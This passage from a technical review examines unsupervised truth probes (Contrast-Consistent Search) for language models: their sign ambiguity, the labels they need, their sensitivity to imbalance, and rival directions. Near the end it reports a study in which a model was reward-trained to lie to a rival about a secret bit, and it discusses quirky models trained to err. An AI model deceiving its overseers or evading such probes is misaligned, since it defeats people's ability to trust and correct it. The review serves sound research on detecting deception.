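Reversing the signs of *w* and *b* turns every output *p* into 1 − *p*, so a pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.1 becomes a pair with 0.1 and 0.9. The consistency loss is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the two probes give opposite answers to the question. Because each pair contains exactly one true text and one false text, a direction for falsehood satisfies both conditions as well as a direction for truth does.

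Reversing the direction changes the loss slightly when a pair's outputs don't add up to 1. A pair with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.05, while the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, have a total loss of 0.02. This difference depends on whether the outputs add up to more or less than 1, which doesn't indicate which text is true. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric confidence loss, the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. With this version, reversal never changes the total loss.

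The ambiguity affects how researchers interpret CCS today. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and distinguishes a model that internally accepts the safe statements from one that accepts the harmful ones. Reversing the probe turns either pattern into the other and leaves both of the paper's consistency measures unchanged. The distinction is therefore meaningful only if something other than the CCS loss has fixed the sign.

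### Results from 2022 and later

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models that are now several generations old. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, logical entailment, story endings, common sense and general questions. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. Logistic regression, which they treated as a ceiling, could therefore train on up to 600 labeled examples per dataset. The "direct answers" below are the model's own choices between the two answers, after an adjustment that makes both equally common.

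| Model | Direct answers | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat the direct answers by 4 points on average but scored 12.5 points below logistic regression, so labels still helped considerably. These averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

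Much of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than the particular losses. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the differences *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ vary most, and it reached 70.1%. In the experiments of Fry and colleagues, the same method averaged 73.1% and CCS 71.1%. Their new loss reached 75.6%, but they tuned one of its settings with labels.

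CCS also transferred between datasets. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately and chose the better sign on each test set. Someone with only a few labels would need a sign fixed on one dataset to remain correct on another, and the transfer figures don't measure whether it does.

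Later results vary more by dataset than these averages suggest. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starts per dataset, using the activation at the answer. Average accuracy was 99% or 100% on statements about cities, Spanish-English translations and comparisons of numbers, and 93% on Amazon reviews. It was 59% on a test of causes and effects and 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. CCS can therefore work on a model that predicts text one token at a time, even though its average accuracy was low on GPT-J, another such model.

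### How many unlabeled pairs it takes

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with different numbers of unlabeled contrast pairs, averaging accuracy over 32 random samples at each size. Accuracy rose with the number of pairs, but CCS often did well with very few, and sometimes with just one. Results with one pair varied widely between datasets.

A researcher can produce thousands more of these pairs without labeling anything, so a small *k* saves computing time but doesn't reduce labeling. A small *k* is evidence that the direction is prominent in the activations, but it doesn't measure how many labels a usable probe needs.

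The search cannot train on a single unlabeled pair (*k* = 1) if the averages it subtracts come from that pair alone. The average of one activation is that activation, so subtracting it leaves zero and there is nothing to fit. Training on one pair requires computing the two averages from a larger unlabeled collection.

Burns and colleagues used test labels to choose the sign and also used labels to balance every dataset, so that each of the two answers was correct equally often.

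### Why the balance of answers matters

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why the normalization step depends on ground-truth balance. Every contrast pair contains one true and one false text, so the texts as a whole are always balanced, but the answers may be unbalanced because "Yes" could be correct for most of the questions.

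Suppose that truth adds μ to an activation and falsehood subtracts μ. If "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, these contributions average to zero in both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so normalization does not change them. If "Yes" is correct for 90%, the contributions average +0.8μ in the "Yes" texts and −0.8μ in the "No" texts. Normalization removes both averages, along with the difference between the two words.

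When the answer to 90% of the questions is "Yes", normalization shrinks the displacement *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ for those questions from 2μ to 0.4μ, and increases its size for the "No" questions, from −2μ to −3.6μ. The displacements for the "Yes" questions are then so close to zero that a little noise can reverse their answers. The truth direction also becomes harder to find, because the variance that truth adds to the displacements drops to 36% of what it would be if the two answers were equally common. If "Yes" is always correct, normalization removes the average effect of truth entirely.

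The post tested this by removing examples from two of the datasets Burns and colleagues used. CCS became considerably worse on film reviews once the balance reached 20/80, and on RTE at about 10/90.

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS on Llama 3.1 8B with solutions to school mathematics problems, and their results only partly fit this argument. CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the argument predicts, but when all of them were incorrect, it did about as well as on a balanced set, or better. They had no explanation for this, and the argument doesn't explain it either, because it treats the two cases as symmetric.

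Balancing a dataset exactly requires labeling every question in it, whereas fixing the sign takes only a few labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest instead using the model's own answers as rough labels to resample the training set. They did not test this, and they note that it could fail if the model's answers follow something other than truth. Until there is a reliable remedy, a CCS probe trained on questions of unknown balance has a hidden weakness that the few labels used to fix its sign can't repair.

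### Fixing the sign without any labels

Burns and colleagues propose a way to find the sign from logic alone. Suppose the probe gives two statements opposite answers. If it separates true from false correctly, one statement is true and the other is false, but we don't yet know which. Joining them with "and" therefore makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The researcher scores the joined statements with the probe and labels the end of the direction where the "and" statements fall as false.

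They describe this as possible in principle but report no test of it. The method can tolerate some mistakes by the probe. If the probe is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two statements that it places at opposite ends differ in truth value in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, they are both true or both false, equally often, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement in 91% of cases overall. For a probe that is right 70% of the time, the figure is 79%. Because joined statements need no labels, a researcher could average over thousands of them.

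The weakness is that a joined statement is a new kind of statement. If the direction does not work on sentences with "and" and "or", the errors are systematic, and averaging can't remove them. The language model also has to represent whether the combination is true, which is harder than representing whether each part is true.

Knowing that one class is more common can also fix the sign. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010) proves this for a mixture of two normal distributions. If the classes have known, unequal shares, unlabeled data determine which distribution belongs to which class. Similarly, a researcher who knows that most answers are "No" could assign "No" to the larger group. But CCS works best when the answers are balanced, in which case neither group is larger.

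### How often a few labels pick the wrong sign

Labels are the more dependable option, and the number needed follows from a short calculation. Let *q* be the accuracy that the direction would have with the correct sign. The researcher labels *m* questions, compares the labels with the probe's answers, and reverses the probe if more than half disagree. This goes wrong when the probe happens to be mistaken on most of the labeled questions. If its errors are independent, the chance of that is

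C(*m*, *j*)(1 − *q*)ʲ*q*^(*m*−*j*), summed over every *j* greater than *m*/2

With *q* = 0.9 and three labels, the probe has to be wrong on two or three of them. The chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Other cases look like this:

| Accuracy with the correct sign | 1 label | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
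| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% | 2% |

Five labels are plenty for a good direction, but for a mediocre one they leave about a one-in-six chance of a probe that is wrong more often than right. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(*q* − ½)², so a direction with 60% accuracy needs about sixteen times as many labels as one with 90%. If a coin toss settles ties, adding a label to make the total even doesn't improve reliability, so two labels are exactly as reliable as one.

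Counting votes also discards information, because a score far from zero is stronger evidence of the correct sign than a score close to zero. A researcher can instead multiply each score by +1 or −1 according to its label, add up the results, and reverse the probe if the total is negative. If the scores are normally distributed around two opposite means with equal spread, this lowers the risk of choosing the wrong sign from about 2% to 0.4% at 70% accuracy with 25 labels, and from 2% to 0.5% at 60% accuracy with 101 labels.

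If one label in ten is wrong at random, a probe with 90% accuracy agrees with only 82% of the labels, and the chance of picking the wrong sign from five labels rises from 0.9% to 4.4%. Correlated errors by the probe do more harm. For example, a direction might have one sign on affirmative statements and the opposite sign on negated ones, in which case twenty labels on affirmative statements can't show its sign on the negated ones. The table applies to labels drawn at random from the statements on which the researcher will use the probe.

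### The exponential value of labels

The rapid fall along the rows of the table is an instance of a general result that Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover published in 1995. In their model, each data point belongs to one of two classes and is drawn from that class's distribution, so unlabeled data come from a mixture of the two distributions. They assume that the researcher has unlimited unlabeled data and that the mixture is identifiable, meaning that only one pair of distributions could have produced it. The researcher can then work out both distributions exactly and needs labels only to tell which distribution belongs to which class.

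*Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of such results, gives the rate. The excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, shrinks roughly like ρⁿ for *n* labels, where

ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(*f*₁*f*₂)

Here η is the share of one class, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the densities of the two distributions, and the integral measures their overlap. For equally common Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ and a noise variance of 1, ρ equals e^(−|μ|²/2). With |μ| = 2 this is 0.135, so each further label cuts the excess error to about a seventh. The survey contrasts this with the excess error of methods that make weaker assumptions, which typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

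This result depends heavily on its assumptions. With finite unlabeled data, the researcher knows the two distributions only approximately. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), a second paper by Castelli and Cover, from 1996, shows that when the class shares are unknown as well, the exponential rate holds if the number of unlabeled examples grows faster than eⁿ, where n is the number of labeled examples. For ten labels eⁿ is about 22,000, and for twenty it is about 485 million. The condition concerns growth in the limit and sets no minimum for a particular experiment, but it does show how heavily the result relies on unlabeled data.

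Identifiability is the harder assumption to defend for truth probes. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that the 1995 argument fails when unlabeled data do not reveal the true mixture. Activations can form groups by topic, sentiment or wording as well as by truth, and nothing in unlabeled data shows which grouping corresponds to truth. Ben-David, Lu and Pál concluded more generally that unlabeled data can't improve guarantees about the number of labels needed unless one makes very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed.

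CCS assumes that the direction that best satisfies its losses is the truth direction. If so, a few labels are enough to fix its sign. If the direction tracks sentiment instead, more labels will quickly determine which end agrees with truth slightly more often, but the probe will remain poor.

### When a supervised probe overtakes

Labels used only to choose a direction's sign soon stop improving accuracy. If a CCS direction with the correct sign is 71.2% accurate, the average that Burns and colleagues report, its expected accuracy is 59% when one label is used to choose the sign, 65% with five and about 71% with 25. Further labels add almost nothing. A supervised probe starts near 50% and improves more slowly, but it continues to improve as labels are added.

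The Gaussian learning curve for a mass-mean probe gives a rough estimate of how many labels a supervised probe needs to overtake CCS. If the supervised ceiling is 83.7%, the average for logistic regression, then |μ| ≈ 0.98. Accuracy then depends on the ratio of the number of labels *n* to the effective dimension *d*. It is 61% when *n*/*d* is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 81% when it is 5, and it passes CCS's 71.2% when the ratio is about 0.5. The supervised probe would therefore overtake CCS at about 50 labels if *d* is 100, and at about 2,000 if *d* is 4,096.

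The crossing point is higher when the unsupervised direction is better. The same calculation gives 0.29 times *d* for GPT-J, where CCS did poorly, and 0.68 times *d* for UnifiedQA, where CCS came closer to the ceiling.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. It applies one Gaussian model to averages over many models and datasets, and it uses the accuracy of logistic regression as the limit for a different kind of probe. That accuracy came from a finite number of labels, so the true limit may be higher, in which case the supervised probe would overtake CCS with fewer labels. The calculation still shows that CCS has its largest advantage when labels are scarce relative to the effective dimension, and that there is no fixed number of labels at which it loses that advantage.

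### Putting labels into the search

A researcher who has more labels than the sign requires need not choose between the two methods. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research organization, published VINC-S, which combines unlabeled and labeled data in one objective. It looks for the direction *w* of length 1 that maximizes

*w* · (α*A*₁ + β*A*₂ + γ*A*₃ + σ*A*₄)*w*

The *A*₁ term is larger for directions along which activations vary a lot. The *A*₂ term is larger when paraphrases of one statement get similar scores, and the *A*₃ term is larger when the two texts in a contrast pair get opposite scores. The *A*₄ term uses labels and is larger when the average true and average false activations are farther apart along the direction. The researcher sets the four weights α, β, γ and σ. If only σ is above zero, the solution is the mass-mean direction. If *A*₁ and *A*₃ have equal weight and the others have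 none, the method is equivalent to principal component analysis on the pairs. The solution is an eigenvector for any choice of weights, so it doesn't depend on a random start.

The VINC-S objective uses labels but still doesn't determine the sign of the direction *w*. Every term, including the labeled one, is quadratic in *w*, so *w* and −*w* receive the same value. EleutherAI therefore uses labels a second time, choosing the sign with the higher AUROC on labeled examples.

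The tests used "quirky" models, which had been trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, VINC-S at its best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mass-mean direction and 0.611 for principal component analysis. The team described all the effects as small and the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. Adding the labeled term helped somewhat, but no more than adding the variance term, which needs no labels.

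Canavan and colleagues tried a similar mixture in 2026, adding the CCS loss on unlabeled target questions to an ordinary supervised loss on easy labeled statements that compare two numbers. Unlike the labeled term in VINC-S, this supervised loss changes when the direction is reversed, so the easy labels also fix the sign. The mixture sometimes did better than either loss alone, but it did not reliably overcome unbalanced training sets or features more prominent than truth.

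## Using labels to choose among several candidate directions

A few labels can determine the sign of a direction, but that helps only if the direction tracks truth rather than sentiment or someone's opinion. In 2022 Collin Burns, first author on the CCS paper, argued that researchers would need very little further information to identify the right direction.

### The argument that few bits remain

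Burns was considering a future language model with more knowledge than people have. He expected it to represent only a few features that behave like truth, in the sense that a statement and its negation get opposite values. These probably include whether the statement is true, because this helps a model predict the text that follows, and whether a person would call it true. They probably don't include whether Bill Gates in particular would call it true, unless the prompt is about him.

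Researchers could then list these features by running a search such as CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. If one of the listed features is the model's own belief about what is true, they only have to identify it. Choosing among eight features takes three bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Burns expected researchers to need one to three bits at this stage, and thought that even needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 features, would make little difference.

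He hoped to supply these bits without labels. But if people can judge some statements reliably, labels are the obvious source, and the argument then implies that very few are needed. This requires that the list of candidates be short and that the candidates disagree about statements people can label.

### Twenty directions that work almost equally well

In 2023 Fabien Roger tested how many directions would pass for a truth direction in two of the models from the CCS paper, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

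Even probes with random weights and no training did well once Roger had chosen their signs with the test labels, though CCS and supervised probes did better. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the difference between the two activations in a contrast pair has a truth component of length *a*, plus noise with total variance *b*² spread over many directions. A random direction picks up some of each, and with the better sign its average accuracy is

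½ + arctan(*a*/*b*)/π

This is 75% if *a* and *b* are equal and 90% if *a* is three times *b*. Contrast pairs are meant to make truth a large part of the difference, so a random probe can score far above 50% if its sign is chosen the same way as the sign of the CCS probe. That makes it a fair baseline for CCS.

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first direction and 91% for the second. Ordinary CCS did not reveal these other directions when Roger ran it on a single dataset from ten random starts, because it returned roughly the same direction each time.

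Another of his tests seems to support the opposite conclusion. He used labels to compute the mass-mean direction and removed every activation's component along that direction. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%.

These results are compatible. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false statements have the activation (−1, −1). Each of the two perpendicular axes separates the classes perfectly. If we remove the first axis, the second still separates them, but removing the direction (1, 1) moves every activation to (0, 0). Each axis measures part of a single difference. Roger's 20 directions may likewise measure parts of one difference spread over many dimensions, rather than 20 separate features.

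However, the drop to 50% is weak evidence for this. Removing the mean difference makes the two class means equal in any dataset, and most linear probes then fail, except on datasets where a few extreme values dominate the means.

### Twenty bits and twenty labels

Roger concluded that Burns's count of remaining bits was too low. Combinations of the 20 directions are often good candidates too, so the truth direction could be any of them. If each direction is either included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Identifying one of them takes 20 bits, whereas identifying one of the 20 directions takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3.

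This correctly counts the information needed to name one exact combination, but it is a poor estimate of the number of labels needed for a good probe. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, which is at most 17% of statements. Picking the worse one lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, so it is hardly worth collecting any labels to choose between them.

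The figure of 20 bits also assumes that each direction has only two settings, in or out. Allowing directions to be reversed as well would raise the count to 32 bits, and allowing continuous weights would make it infinite. Fitting 20 continuous weights is still an ordinary supervised problem, however. In the even-noise Gaussian model with |μ| = 2, a mass-mean probe confined to 20 dimensions reaches about 96% accuracy with 20 labels, close to its ceiling of 98%.

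If the combinations classify statements differently and only one is acceptable, finding it takes at least 20 bits of information. This usually requires more than 20 labels, because a label provides a full bit only when the candidates split evenly on the statement. When 19 of 20 equally plausible candidates agree, the label provides 0.29 bits on average, and when all 20 agree it provides none. Labeling mistakes reduce the information further. If one label in ten is wrong at random, each provides at most 0.53 bits, so at least 38 labels are needed to supply 20 bits.

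### How many labels pick the best candidate

A researcher usually wants an accurate direction rather than one exact combination, and there is a simple upper limit on the number of labels needed to find one. Suppose there are *K* fixed candidates with known signs, and the best is more accurate than each of the others by at least *g*. The researcher labels *m* randomly chosen statements and keeps the candidate that agrees with the most labels.

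Compare the best candidate with one rival. Award +1 for each statement on which only the best candidate is right, −1 for each on which only the rival is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected award is at least *g*, and the rival can win or tie only if the average award over the *m* statements is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than e^(−*mg*²/2). There are *K* − 1 rivals, so the chance that any of them wins is less than *K* times this. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

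*m* = (2/*g*²) ln(*K*/δ)

With δ = 0.05, a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these numbers:

| Lead of the best candidate | 20 candidates | 2²⁰ candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 labels | 135 labels |
| 0.2 | 300 | 843 |
| 0.1 | 1,199 | 3,372 |

The number of candidates has little effect on the number of labels needed. Going from 20 candidates to a million multiplies the labels by 2.8, which is less than the fourfold increase from halving the lead. If the signs are unknown, each direction counts as two candidates, which raises the first entry from 48 to 54. If no candidate leads by *g*, the same number of labels still gives a 95% probability that the chosen candidate is less than *g* below the best.

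*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proves nearly the same bound for choosing among classifiers that fit the same training data equally well. Its bound has 2*K* instead of *K* because the proof bounds the error in each classifier's measured accuracy separately.

The researcher has to fix the candidates before looking at the labels. If they instead try new combinations until one matches the labels, *K* has to include every combination they could have tried, and it can then be enormous.

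### Labeling only the disagreements

When two candidates agree on a statement, its label changes both scores equally, so it can't help choose between them. Suppose two candidates disagree on 10% of statements, and the better one is right on three quarters of those and so leads by 5 percentage points. The researcher needs about 2,950 random labels according to the formula, but this is very cautious because the formula ignores how often the candidates agree. A calculation that accounts for agreement gives about 100. If the researcher labels only statements on which the candidates disagree, nine labels are enough to choose correctly 95% of the time.

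This last calculation is the same as the one for choosing the sign of a direction that is 75% accurate, because a direction and its reverse are two candidates that disagree on every statement.

Finding the disagreements requires no labels, since the researcher can run the candidates on unlabeled statements and compare their answers. Lee and colleagues built an image-classification method around this idea. In their example, the training photographs always show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. The training labels are consistent with both, but a single labeled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which one the classifier had learned.

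Their method trains one network with several outputs. Training makes each output fit the labeled training images and pushes the outputs toward statistically independent answers on unlabeled images from the new setting. They chose independent rather than opposite answers because a classifier and its exact reverse rely on the same feature. The researcher then labels the images on which the outputs disagree most and keeps the most accurate output.

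In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, this method did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. In one such test, on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, using 16 labels to choose between two outputs gave an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 61% for ordinary training. These tests used image classifiers with few candidates, so the exact counts may not carry over to truth probes.

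However, the statements on which two candidates disagree are not a representative sample. Labeling them can show which candidate is better, but neither candidate's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on statements in general.

### A theory of compatible classifiers

Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, give a general theory of searching for classifiers without labels and then using labels to choose among them. Their compatibility function scores, from 0 to 1, how well a classifier suits an unlabeled example or a small group of examples, such as a contrast pair. The CCS loss plays this role when it penalizes a probe for giving both texts in a pair the same score. A classifier's unlabeled error rate is one minus its average compatibility.

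Unlabeled data can then eliminate incompatible classifiers, and labels have to choose only among the rest. If the correct classifier makes no mistakes and is perfectly compatible, and there are enough unlabeled examples, the number of labels that suffices for an error rate of at most ε is

(1/ε)[ln *N* + ln(2/δ)]

where *N* is the number of classifiers whose unlabeled error rate is at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 67 labels when *N* is 20 and 176 when *N* is 2²⁰. The formula contains 1/ε rather than a square because one candidate is perfect, so a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rival.

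If the correct classifier itself has an unlabeled error rate *t*, the researcher has to keep every classifier with a rate up to *t* + 2ε, which increases *N*. This is a concern for CCS because Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, and a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.2. If accurate probes can have a higher loss than a constant probe, requiring a low loss is a poor way to remove inaccurate ones.

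Activation space contains infinitely many directions, so Balcan and Blum count groups of classifiers that classify the data in nearly the same way, instead of counting each classifier separately. If the activations form two well-separated clouds, infinitely many boundaries fit between them, but they all classify the data alike and count as one. By this measure, Roger's million combinations might amount to only a few candidates.

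A probe needs very few labels when the groups are few and far apart. Balcan and Blum prove an extreme case for examples with two parts, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. If each part is enough to classify the example, and the parts are otherwise independent, a linear classifier can reach any desired accuracy from a single label. They also note that unlabeled data can hurt if the compatibility assumption is wrong, because the search then ranks the correct classifier behind many incorrect ones.

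### Features more prominent than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss alone rules out almost no candidate probes. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, defines a probe that gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. This probe's outputs are always opposite and confident, so its loss is zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 questions in two, and under the selection formula, choosing among that many candidates requires more than 1,000 labels.

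The proof covers probes of any form, but a linear probe probably can't make most of these divisions. The division CCS finds depends on the model's activations and the training procedure, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what it finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word in both texts of a contrast pair. Accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

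Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* how a word shared by both texts could give them opposite scores. A model may also represent combinations of features along separate directions. One such combination has a positive value for texts that pair "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and a negative value for the other two pairings. Its values are opposite for the two texts in every pair, so it satisfies the CCS loss, but the answer it gives depends only on the added word.

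Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments with prompts closer to ordinary text. In one, they inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice before asking for the sentiment of a review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. They note that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. In a topic classification task, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

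Labels would easily eliminate some of these rivals. The added word matches the sentiment half the time, so if the list also included a sentiment direction with 90% accuracy, that direction would be right on 90% of the examples where the two disagree. Three labels on such examples would be enough to pick the sentiment direction 97% of the time. Logistic regression, which uses labels throughout, worked well in all the experiments. But CCS returns only one direction, so labels can't be used to select a different one.

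Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that a full list of truth-like features would be short. Internet text reflects superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and representing them all would help a model predict that text. In a post accompanying the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid empirical evidence for this. They made a dataset of claims linked to a political stance and to mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would find those beliefs, but they got mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought their hypothesis was probably right. Nobody has yet counted the truth-like features in a large model, so neither side has much evidence about how many there are.

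### Removing rivals and ranking the rest

Laurito and colleagues found a way to remove some competing directions without labels. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which largely cancels truth but keeps whatever the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalize each cluster separately, so the search can no longer pick up the difference between clusters.

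The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. "PCA" is principal component analysis on the differences within pairs.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalization | Normalization by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so labels still had an advantage. The method probably also needs balanced answers within every cluster, as ordinary CCS needs them across the whole dataset.

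Clustering doesn't help when a prompt changes whose knowledge the model represents. Laurito and colleagues asked about common misconceptions with a plain prompt and with one that introduced a careful professor. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. Clustering changed neither figure by more than a percentage point. Logistic regression scored 81% with both prompts.

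Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue version of CCS returns a ranked list of directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two texts in a pair take opposite positions along it. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, which suggests that the contrast pairs had isolated a single feature. The eigenvalues were more even on the datasets where CCS gave different results from different random starts.

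Having a list of candidate directions helped on COPA, a test of causes and effects. The top direction was only 53% accurate, but the second was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of 30 ordinary CCS runs. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction and found that it tracked sentiment, because one of the two possible answers often described a more pleasant event than the other.

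If the two directions make independent errors and their signs are known, a researcher who labels about 20 examples on which they disagree would choose the second one 95% of the time. Without the list of candidates, the researcher could use those labels to determine the sign of the sentiment direction and get a probe that is barely more accurate than guessing.

### When every label fits both candidates

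All of these counts assume that the candidates disagree on some statement that the researcher can label. This assumption can fail for two of the directions in Schouten and Bloem's analysis of city statements. One tracks whether a statement is true, and the other tracks whether the claim inside it is true before any "not" is applied. The two agree on every affirmative statement, so only labels on negated statements can separate them.

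When the candidates are truth and what a person would say, there may be no such statement. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so labels there can't distinguish them. Where people are wrong, their labels match what a person would say and so favor the wrong candidate. The lead *g* in the selection formula is zero in the first case and negative in the second, so adding more labels doesn't help in either.

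Burns proposed using confidence to distinguish the model's own belief from the feature for human opinion. On a question that only the model can answer, the feature for human opinion should be close to 0.5, and the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. Farquhar and colleagues object in their post that the competing beliefs need not be a human's. A very capable model might represent an equally capable imagined agent that differs from it only on the point in question, and that agent's beliefs would be just as confident.

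In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted to these conversations could be measuring either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that ranks one of them perfectly ranks the other exactly backwards.

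Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it gave a false answer in every rival conversation used for evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted only to ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The mixed probes had about 700 labeled examples and the ally-only probes about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the two at equal size. But too little data would normally give an AUROC near 0.5 rather than an almost perfect reversal, so the kind of label probably mattered more than the number.

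Flipping the sign of the ally probe would not fully fix it, because the flipped probe would rank the ally conversations backwards. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the mixed and ally directions were 54 to 58 degrees apart, so the labeled rival conversations had changed the direction itself.

Testing on held-out ally conversations doesn't reveal the problem either. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt, one fitted to that prompt and the other to a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversal. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, probes fitted to allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

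In the main experiments the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe might just be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried prompts from which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. On Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested deceived rivals reliably on these prompts, so Jayabahu couldn't reproduce the main result with them. The remedy also needs labeled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

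## How many labels published experiments needed

The label counts so far come mostly from formulas. Among measured learning curves, one is nearly flat from ten examples per dataset, and another is still rising at 153,000 examples. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how hard they made the test, so the numbers are hard to interpret without those details.

### Ten examples from each of 41 datasets

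Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a single truth direction that works across many tasks. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, and had GPT-4 write convincing false answers for most of the datasets that lacked them. They trained probes on 41 datasets and measured transfer accuracy on the other eight, which covered three tasks absent from the training data: short factual answers, news summaries and sentence completion.

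Liu and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B-chat with up to 800 examples per dataset. A logistic probe averaged 69.2% accuracy and a mass-mean probe 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. When the researchers shrank the training sets, as few as ten examples per dataset gave comparable accuracy.

Ten examples from each of 41 datasets make 410 labels, compared with up to 32,800 at the larger size. But Liu and colleagues used other labels to help choose which attention heads to probe. These heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and LLaMA-2-7B-chat has 1,024 of them. The researchers trained a preliminary probe on each head and measured its accuracy on 100 validation examples from every training dataset. For each dataset they kept the one, two or four most accurate heads, and the final probe used the combined outputs of all the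 chosen heads.

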